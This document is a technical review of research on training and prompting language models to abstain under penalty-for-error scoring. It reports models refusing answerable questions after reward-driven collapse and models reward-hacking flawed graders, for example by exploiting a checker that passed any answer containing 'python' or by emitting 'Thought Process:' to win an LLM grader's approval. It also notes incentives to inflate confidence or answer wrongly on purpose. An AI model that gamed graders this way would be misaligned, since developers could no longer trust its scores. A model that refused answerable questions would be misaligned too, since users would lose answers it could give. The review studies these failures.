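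False rejections become a serious problem at high penalties. With L = 9 and the rule-based grader, a model that is certain of its answer earns on average 0.896 − 9 × 0.104 = −0.04, so it does better to abstain on everything. Answering is worthwhile at some levels of p and not at others only if t lies between f and 1 − g. Rad and colleagues' condition for training to favour right answers over wrong ones is only that the grader passes a larger share of the right ones (f < 1 − g). Training with a grader that meets this condition can therefore improve a model's maths without teaching it when to abstain.

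The grader's error rates may also change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader working without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. This raises f, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 0.32 to 0.83. Ignoring false rejections, a penalty of 3 would give a threshold of 0.63 for the weaker models and none for the stronger ones, which would gain points on average by always answering. The same grader rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. At a penalty of 3, a model would lose points on average by answering those hardest problems even if it always got them right.

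The calculation also assumes that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". After training, the model got 0.6% of arithmetic tasks right, compared with 85.6% when the checker lacked this flaw. In another, a language model used as a grader tended to approve replies with stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". For replies like these, f is close to 1 however rare the error was at the start. Raising L has almost no effect, because the grader hardly ever applies the penalty.

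## What training does with an abstention reward

A rational adviser facing the abstention contract (1 point for a right answer, −L for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining) answers only when its probability p of being correct exceeds the threshold t. It needs no practice, and its choice on one question doesn't affect the next. A neural network learns its behaviour through thousands of small parameter adjustments, and an adjustment that improves its reply to one question also changes its replies to others. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training with this contract made some models more reliable and made others refuse every question.

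### From a score to a change in behaviour

These experiments use policy-gradient methods. The training program estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average score of the model's replies, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability a and otherwise abstains. Its average score is a × m, where m = p − L(1 − p) is the average score of an answer. The network sets a through another number, v, the log-odds of answering. If v is 0, the model answers half the time, at 2 it answers 88% of the time, and at −4.6 only 1%. Raising v slightly changes the average score at a rate of

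a(1 − a) × m.

Training therefore raises v when m is positive, which is exactly when p is above t, so the direction of change agrees with the threshold rule. The factor a(1 − a) affects only how fast v changes. It is largest when the model answers half the time and close to zero when it nearly always answers or nearly always abstains.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training for one purpose doesn't spoil the model's other abilities. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities for replies differ from the starting model's. Most of the experiments also rescale rewards by the average and standard deviation of each group of replies, as described earlier. The usual method for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

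### Fixed rewards for abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They tried three rewards for abstaining, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
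| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, wrong answers fell by more than half and right answers increased. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced right answers by 6.1 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 3.6. If the two models differ only in when they abstain, the extra abstentions were on questions with about a 63% chance of a right answer, where a rational adviser would also have added them.

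Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the model trained at a threshold of 0.75 would come first, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried similar rewards on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The models answered medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

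| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. Before training, and with no option to abstain, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. Granite began abstaining on most questions once the threshold rose above its average accuracy, at which point answering every question would lose points. Qwen's average accuracy was above every threshold in the table.

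By contrast, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended maths problems before training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the maths problems, that version abstained on 39% of them, but it got only 35% right, compared with 46% before any training.

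The mix of training questions can also move a model from rarely abstaining to always abstaining. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about who held a post or was married to whom at a given time. Some had no answer in the accompanying text. "No Answer" earned 1 point on those questions and nothing on the rest, where a right answer earned up to 2. The model largely ignored the option to abstain when 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, but always abstained when half were. Both results are what one would expect from a model that hadn't learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, since always abstaining would earn it an average of 0.124 points per question on the first mix and 0.5 on the second.

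### The abstention trap

A fixed reward can also fail because of what happens early in training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from Google searches, with the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 that worked in *TruthRL*. Most groups of replies that mixed abstentions with answers contained no right answers. In such a group, abstaining always gets a higher reward than answering, so the model abstains more and has fewer chances to find right answers. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. In runs with a batch size of 64, abstention quickly reached 100% and learning stopped, because the model learns from differences in reward within a group and every reply now received the same reward.

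Rescaling makes the trap worse by hiding how small the reward for abstaining is. In a group of eight replies with seven wrong answers that earn 0 and one abstention, the abstention's rescaled reward is √7, or about 2.65, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.95.

This may explain a result in Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. With no credit for abstaining, the model got 49% of questions right. With a credit of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of them, even though a rational agent offered 0.05 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would abstain only when it had less than a 5% chance of being right.

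The collapse didn't occur when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model beforehand on 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model. With a credit of 0.2, training then produced 48.8% right answers and 23.9% abstentions. A model that can already search presumably finds enough right answers early in training for answering to earn more reward than abstaining.

### Rewards adjusted to each question

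Gao and colleagues address this by making the reward depend on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If any reply in the group is right, right answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage, half of the data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which a group with only errors and abstentions has no effect. In the second stage, all of the data uses the adjusted reward.

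| Training | Llama (right / wrong / abstained) | Qwen (right / wrong / abstained) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Fixed abstention reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| Adjusted reward, two stages | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

The adjusted reward preserved many right answers but also allowed more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank it first by a measure that gives extra weight to answering. By the contract's score with a penalty of 1, it narrowly beats the fixed reward for Llama (26.0 points to 23.4) but loses to it for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8).

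The adjustment also changes the threshold. An abstention now earns 1 only if no other reply in the group is correct. With groups of eight and a model that nearly always answers, abstaining has the higher average reward only if (1 − p)⁷ is greater than p, so p must be below about 0.2. If the model already abstains nine times in ten, the group contains fewer right answers and the threshold rises to about 0.63. Both figures ignore the rescaling. A developer can't set this threshold directly, and the average reward for abstaining rises as the model abstains more often.

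That may be why the first stage matters. Without it, Llama got only 36.0% right. But when the first stage used the right-or-wrong reward for all the data, abstention disappeared and did not return.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on each question before this training and set the credit for abstaining at 1 minus that rate raised to a power γ, the "courage" factor. A separate correction lowers the credit when the model abstains more than expected across a batch and raises it when it abstains less.

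For a rational adviser, and ignoring the batch correction, this scheme amounts to a single fixed threshold. If the estimates are right, answering is better when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 0.5 when γ = 1 and about 0.25 when γ = 0.2, the value that worked best. But the scheme made a large difference to the network. Without the example searches, the network gave 45.9% right answers and 24.6% abstentions, whereas even a tiny fixed credit had made it abstain almost every time. The gain was smaller with the example searches, where the adjusted credit gave 52.9% right and about 28% wrong, compared with 48.8% right and about 27% wrong for a fixed credit of 0.2.

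Adjusting the abstention reward doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts before training. Right answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest that the list of questions became outdated as the model learned.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a model can end up refusing questions it is able to answer. This account doesn't depend on rescaling.

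Of the 100 questions from earlier, 60 have a p of 0.95 and 40 have a p of 0.25. Under a penalty of 3, answering an easy question earns 0.8 points on average and answering a hard one earns −2, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But if v is partly a general tendency to answer, shared by all questions, and the model starts by answering 88% of each kind, the easy questions push this tendency up in proportion to 60 × 0.8 = 48 and the hard ones push it down in proportion to 40 × 2 = 80. The tendency falls, and the model answers fewer questions of both kinds.

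One would expect the KL penalty to stop this. For a choice between answering and abstaining, its pull back towards the starting value v₀ is

a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀).

This contains the same factor, a(1 − a), as the effect of the reward. The table shows both effects for an easy question, with β = 0.01.

| Probability of answering | a(1 − a) | Reward's push towards answering | Pull towards starting model |
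|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

Both forces weaken as the model abstains more often. The KL penalty also does little to discourage complete abstention. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the penalty for abstaining on everything is at most about 2.1β, or 0.02 points per question in this example, while doing so avoids an average loss of 0.28.

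Che and colleagues identify three conditions that the collapse needs:

- Answering every training question would lose points on average, so the average p is below t.
- The questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and the signal of confidence that those parameters use stays within fixed limits.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model either takes or doesn't.

If each question had its own v, the collapse wouldn't happen, because the hard questions couldn't affect the easy ones. Each v would settle at v₀ + m/β. In the example, that is 82 for the easy questions and −198 for the hard ones, so the model would answer every easy question and abstain on every hard one.

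With shared parameters, the network can still learn to separate the two groups by giving more weight to its confidence signal, but this learning also slows as answers become rare. The signal has a limited range, so its weight must become large to offset the model's reduced general tendency to answer, and Che and colleagues show that the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. The model can eventually recover if training continues, but the developer may stop long before then.

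A developer could easily miss the problem, because on a chart the average reward appears to improve steadily. It rises from a negative number towards zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

Standard training measures the KL penalty from the trained model to the starting model. Measured in the opposite direction, the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, so the trained model would still give some answers.

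### How the penalty becomes 1

Rescaling rewards within groups adds another distortion once answers are rare. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions, which earn 0, and one wrong answer, which loses L. The average reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the rescaled reward of the wrong answer is

(−L + L/8) ÷ (L√7/8) = −√7.

L cancels out, so a wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 99. A lone right answer gets +2.65. The average effect of answering is therefore 2.65 × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. Training acts as if L were 1, even if the developer chose L = 4.5 to set a threshold of 0.82.

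For a question with a p of 0.7, training then makes answering rarer when the model answers often enough for a group to contain several answers, because the penalty still counts. When there is less than about one answer per group, training makes answering more common. The model settles at roughly one answer per group, so how often it answers depends on the group size, a technical setting unrelated to how much harm errors do.

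Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, at which this distortion changes nothing because the threshold is already 1/2. Their success therefore doesn't show that a higher penalty would work as intended.

### Tests on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues first tested rescaling on real questions by training only a four-parameter rule for answering or abstaining on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect.

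They then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. This time they didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that the rescaling couldn't cause any collapse. The model had to begin each reply with one of two symbols, which showed whether it was answering or refusing. The researchers tracked the model on 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data.

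In all three runs, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it could still produce the correct answers. In matching runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that this signal caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

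The single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step ten, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median recovered to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. One run can't show how often or how quickly such recoveries happen.

Gao and colleagues' abstention trap looks similar, but their explanation relies on groups with no right answers, while Che and colleagues' explanation relies on shared parameters. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run. Gao and colleagues' models also seem to have met the first of the three conditions when training began. The threshold was 50%, and Llama started with 39% right answers and only 6% abstentions. Qwen got only 37% right even after right-or-wrong training had taught it to answer everything.

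Meeting that condition doesn't make collapse inevitable. In *TruthRL*'s tests without retrieved documents, a version of Llama that always answered got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, so answering everything lost points. The version trained with the abstention reward still answered 55% of the questions. Che and colleagues designed their training mixtures to produce the collapse and made the model commit to answering or abstaining in the first symbol of its reply. They haven't tested models that refuse in their own words.

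### Confidence first, abstention later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and the reward combines credit for a right answer with a proper score for that confidence. Afterwards, the developer or user withholds every answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

With a rational adviser, the result is the same. If its p is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.75, it abstains under the penalty contract, and under the new scheme it reports 0.6 and the cut-off removes its answer. The new scheme makes a large difference to a network, because every reply in training contains an answer and so carries information about p. Under a quadratic score, the push on the reported confidence c is 2(p − c). If the model reports 0 on a question with a p of 0.95, the push is 1.9, whereas a model that has almost stopped answering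 gets the tiny pushes in the table above.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained Qwen2.5-7B this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. With stated confidence c, a right answer earned 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c², the same quadratic rule as in the menu of bets. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

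| Training | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence score barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training. On other subjects, the error was less than half that of right-or-wrong training, but at 0.21 it was still large. A user who accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.75 on those subjects would still accept many whose chance of being correct was well below 0.75.

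The choice of score also affects whether a model gains by answering correctly. Under the quadratic rule, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. With 1 point for a right answer plus a logarithmic score, it would earn about −0.19 on average when p is 0.5, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. It would do better to be wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

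Che and colleagues show that, with a quadratic score, the credit for a right answer should be more than 1. At exactly 1, the value Damani and colleagues used, a model with almost no chance of answering a question correctly gains almost nothing by improving. Raising its chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 0.0011 points, compared with 0.0111 if the credit is 2. The score must also vary over its whole range. When Che and colleagues made it constant below a threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence in one simulation stopped at 0.7499.

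In their own runs with a credit of 2, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But they used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, and didn't test confidence stated in words. Damani and colleagues used stated confidence, which the proof covers less well. A model that writes its confidence as text has to choose among numbers, and the push towards a number it rarely writes can also fade.

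Whoever applies the cut-off makes the final decision and can change the cut-off without retraining the model. This works only if the model gains nothing from clearing the cut-off, because otherwise it would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

### Larger models and new subjects

All of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and some runs were short. Jha and colleagues stopped at 500 steps. If Che and colleagues had stopped their 7B run at that point, they would have seen the collapse but not the recovery.

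Stronger models should be less exposed to the collapse, because they get more questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of *AA-Omniscience* right, so it would gain points by answering everything at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, with a threshold of 0.9, it would lose points, since it got about 12% of the questions wrong. A developer could therefore still run into the problem when trying to make a model very cautious, or when training mainly on questions the model finds hard. Adding easy questions would help. With the two kinds of question in the earlier example and a penalty of 3, answering everything stops losing points once about 72% of the questions are easy.

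The evidence on new subjects is mixed. After training on CRAG alone, *TruthRL*'s Llama model also made far fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions, and its average error rate across all four sets fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. On school maths problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with their questions about dates. Before training, their model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test. After reinforcement learning on the easier set of date questions, it abstained on 11 of them. Its abstentions on answerable questions also fell, from 1,047 to 4, so it had almost stopped abstaining altogether. Their reward did not penalize wrong answers, and few of the training questions were unanswerable, so the result is stronger evidence about that reward than about the penalty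 contract.

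## Whether models respond to stakes stated in the prompt

A hospital that uses another company's language model can't retrain it, but the hospital can put a contract in the prompt. For example, it could write that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under a closed rubric, graders may still deduct points for errors, but the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

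To respond as the contract intends, a model must work out the threshold (here 0.75) from the stated points, estimate its chance p of being right, and abstain when p is below the threshold. It must also treat abstaining as an acceptable reply. The points affect the model only as text in the prompt, because nobody awards them and the model's parameters don't change. They can work only if earlier training has made the model respond to such statements.

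### Four models and 4,326 questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They asked each question without a rubric, and then with a rubric that stated a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a threshold of 0, they instructed the model never to abstain. At the other thresholds, they instructed it to abstain when its confidence was below the threshold, and stated the credit for abstaining.

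Another method tested was a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. If not, the reply becomes "I don't know". With a stated threshold of 0, the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The table gives the average points per question.

| Model | Consistency check | L = 0, no rubric | L = 0, rubric | L = 1, no rubric | L = 1, rubric |
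|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

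Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score, most of all Grok 4's. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong. The models must have overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the threshold, and the scores don't show which.

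The check improved the scores at every stated penalty. At a penalty of 1, the check alone scored at least as high as the stated rubric alone for three of the models, and 0.01 lower for Grok 4. Adding the rubric to the check raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.05. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one, but it doesn't rely on the model to account for the stakes.

Telling a model never to abstain had a much clearer effect. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions without a rubric, but on only 1.5% when the rubric told it never to abstain. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong.

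### Penalties that change very little

*Honesty over Accuracy*, whose training experiments appear above, also tested 11 frontier models from 2025 on school maths, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points), allowed to abstain, and asked to maximise their expected score. They typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

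This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA results, but the experiments differ in at least two ways. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, while these models had to derive it from the penalty. SimpleQA also consists of questions about obscure facts, and a model may detect that it lacks a fact more easily than it detects a mistake in a plausible calculation.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told the model the payoffs, required it to state its confidence, and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, to find out whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

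When the prompt included the payoffs, the principles, and a request for confidence, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many little-known facts, and got 36% of those answers wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Removing the principles also raised the share of questions it answered, but by less. Without the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and became worse at choosing which ones to leave unanswered.

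We can use the published coverage and error rates to calculate what each model would have earned under the announced payoffs. The table compares I-CALM with a bare question and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Bare question | Simple instruction | I-CALM | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
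| Llama-3-8B | −0.34 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Models earned much more with I-CALM than with the bare question, but none earned as much as it would have by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini earned more under the simple instruction, which mentions no payoffs, than under I-CALM. Llama earned 0.40 under the simple instruction by abstaining on all but 0.2% of the questions. Zong and colleagues aimed instead to withhold wrong answers without losing right ones, and I-CALM did better by that standard. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones, compared with 88% and 47% under the simple instruction.

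They also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, leaving out the principles. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, although it should raise the confidence threshold for answering to about the same level as increasing the credit for abstaining to 0.99. In the last row, abstaining earns 40 times as much as a right answer, yet the model still gave 68% of its right answers instead of abstaining. Changing the payoffs for right answers and abstentions moved the model's behaviour in the right direction, but by far less than maximizing the expected score would require.

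### The offer of a way out

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of offering abstention. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. Each received 500 factual questions with the rubric from Kalai and colleagues, either alone or with an extra line telling it to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives abstention percentages, including those for two somewhat larger models.

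| Models | Extra line | No rubric | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line made the 12 models abstain on most questions, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made no useful difference with or without that line. Someone who tested only the version with the extra line at 0.9 would see 92% abstention and might conclude that the models were applying a strict threshold.

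A model can follow the rule and still abstain at the same rate at all three thresholds, if it gives nearly every answer less than an even chance of being correct. Moon therefore looked for reversals, such as abstaining at 0.75 and then answering the same question at 0.9. A model that followed the rule and kept the same estimate of p would never do this. Without the extra line, the 12 models reversed on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one reversed on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's estimate of p.

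Moon also removed the need to estimate p by telling the model how likely its answer was to be right and asking whether to give it. With a stated chance of 70%, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers and no question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even when it saw a question and its own answer, so it could partly apply a threshold to a probability it was given. In ordinary use, however, its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold.

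All of these models are far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested. On questions from a version of SimpleQA, none of the four finished small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Whether a model responds to the size of the stakes may therefore depend on its general ability. But the 11 models in *Honesty over Accuracy* were also large, so a large model won't necessarily respond to the stakes.

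In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions and found that adding "I don't know" to the options increased the number of wrong choices. They announced no payoffs. Even so, a rational adviser might switch from one of the original options to "I don't know", but would have no reason to switch from one original option to another.

In another test, Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, left three wrong ones and added one way of declining. On difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. The three phrases aren't quite equivalent, though Guo and colleagues treat them that way. "None of the above" is the correct answer to such a question, and a model that has ruled out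 every option might reasonably choose it over admitting ignorance, but that doesn't excuse choosing a wrong diagnosis.

The medical result looks like the opposite of Moon's, where mentioning abstention in the prompt made it far more common. Moon's extra line was an instruction about the form of the whole reply, while "I don't know" in the medical test was one option in a list, and models have learned from exam questions to search such lists for the right answer. The wording of the option to abstain seems to matter at least as much as its presence.

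### Knowledge that the decision leaves out

One explanation is that models have some information about what they don't know but make poor use of it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this information inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They announced no penalties and used both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that lacks the necessary facts.

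Before writing its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

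To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each candidate part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure on all the gates to open, and separately to close, and noted which ones resisted. Typically about 5% of the network's parts mattered. Those that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

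Strengthening the late parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more in general, much as they did with Moon's extra line. A small separate program that read the activity of all these parts and made the decision itself did better. It decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. Some of the improvement comes from the labelled questions Nguyen and colleagues used to train the program.

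The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given, not questions where a model fails to recall a date that others know. It also leaves open whether stating a penalty would affect these parts of the network. Researchers could test this by stating different penalties and measuring how the margin changes.

A deployer without access to a model's internal activity can still decide which of its answers to withhold. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon took the probability the model assigned to "correct" as its confidence, adjusted this using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below a threshold. Averaged over the 12 models, coverage fell as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

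That doesn't guarantee a better score. At a threshold of 0.5, this method clearly beat the extra line, by 0.067 points per question when abstaining earned 0.5, but the gains at higher thresholds were tiny. When Moon fitted the confidence adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining would have.

### Scores on tests that penalise errors

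The leading models now do better on such tests, largely because they know more. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of *AA-Omniscience* correctly in spring 2026, a record at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly and abstained on about 6%. Its score, right answers minus wrong ones, would be about 20.

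Claude Fable 5.2 scored far higher, at 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57% by the same measure. At GPT-5.5's rate, it would have got about 18% wrong. So about 19 of the 25 percentage points by which errors fell come from answering more questions correctly, and only about 6 from abstaining more often when it couldn't.

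These scores use a single penalty, so they don't show whether either model would abstain more if the stakes were higher. Testing that requires asking the same model the same questions under several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues did.

### An incentive or an instruction?

A model that abstains more when the stated threshold is higher may be responding to the points or just following an instruction. The rubric that Kalai and colleagues used can't distinguish these explanations, because it includes both a payoff and an instruction to abstain below a given probability.

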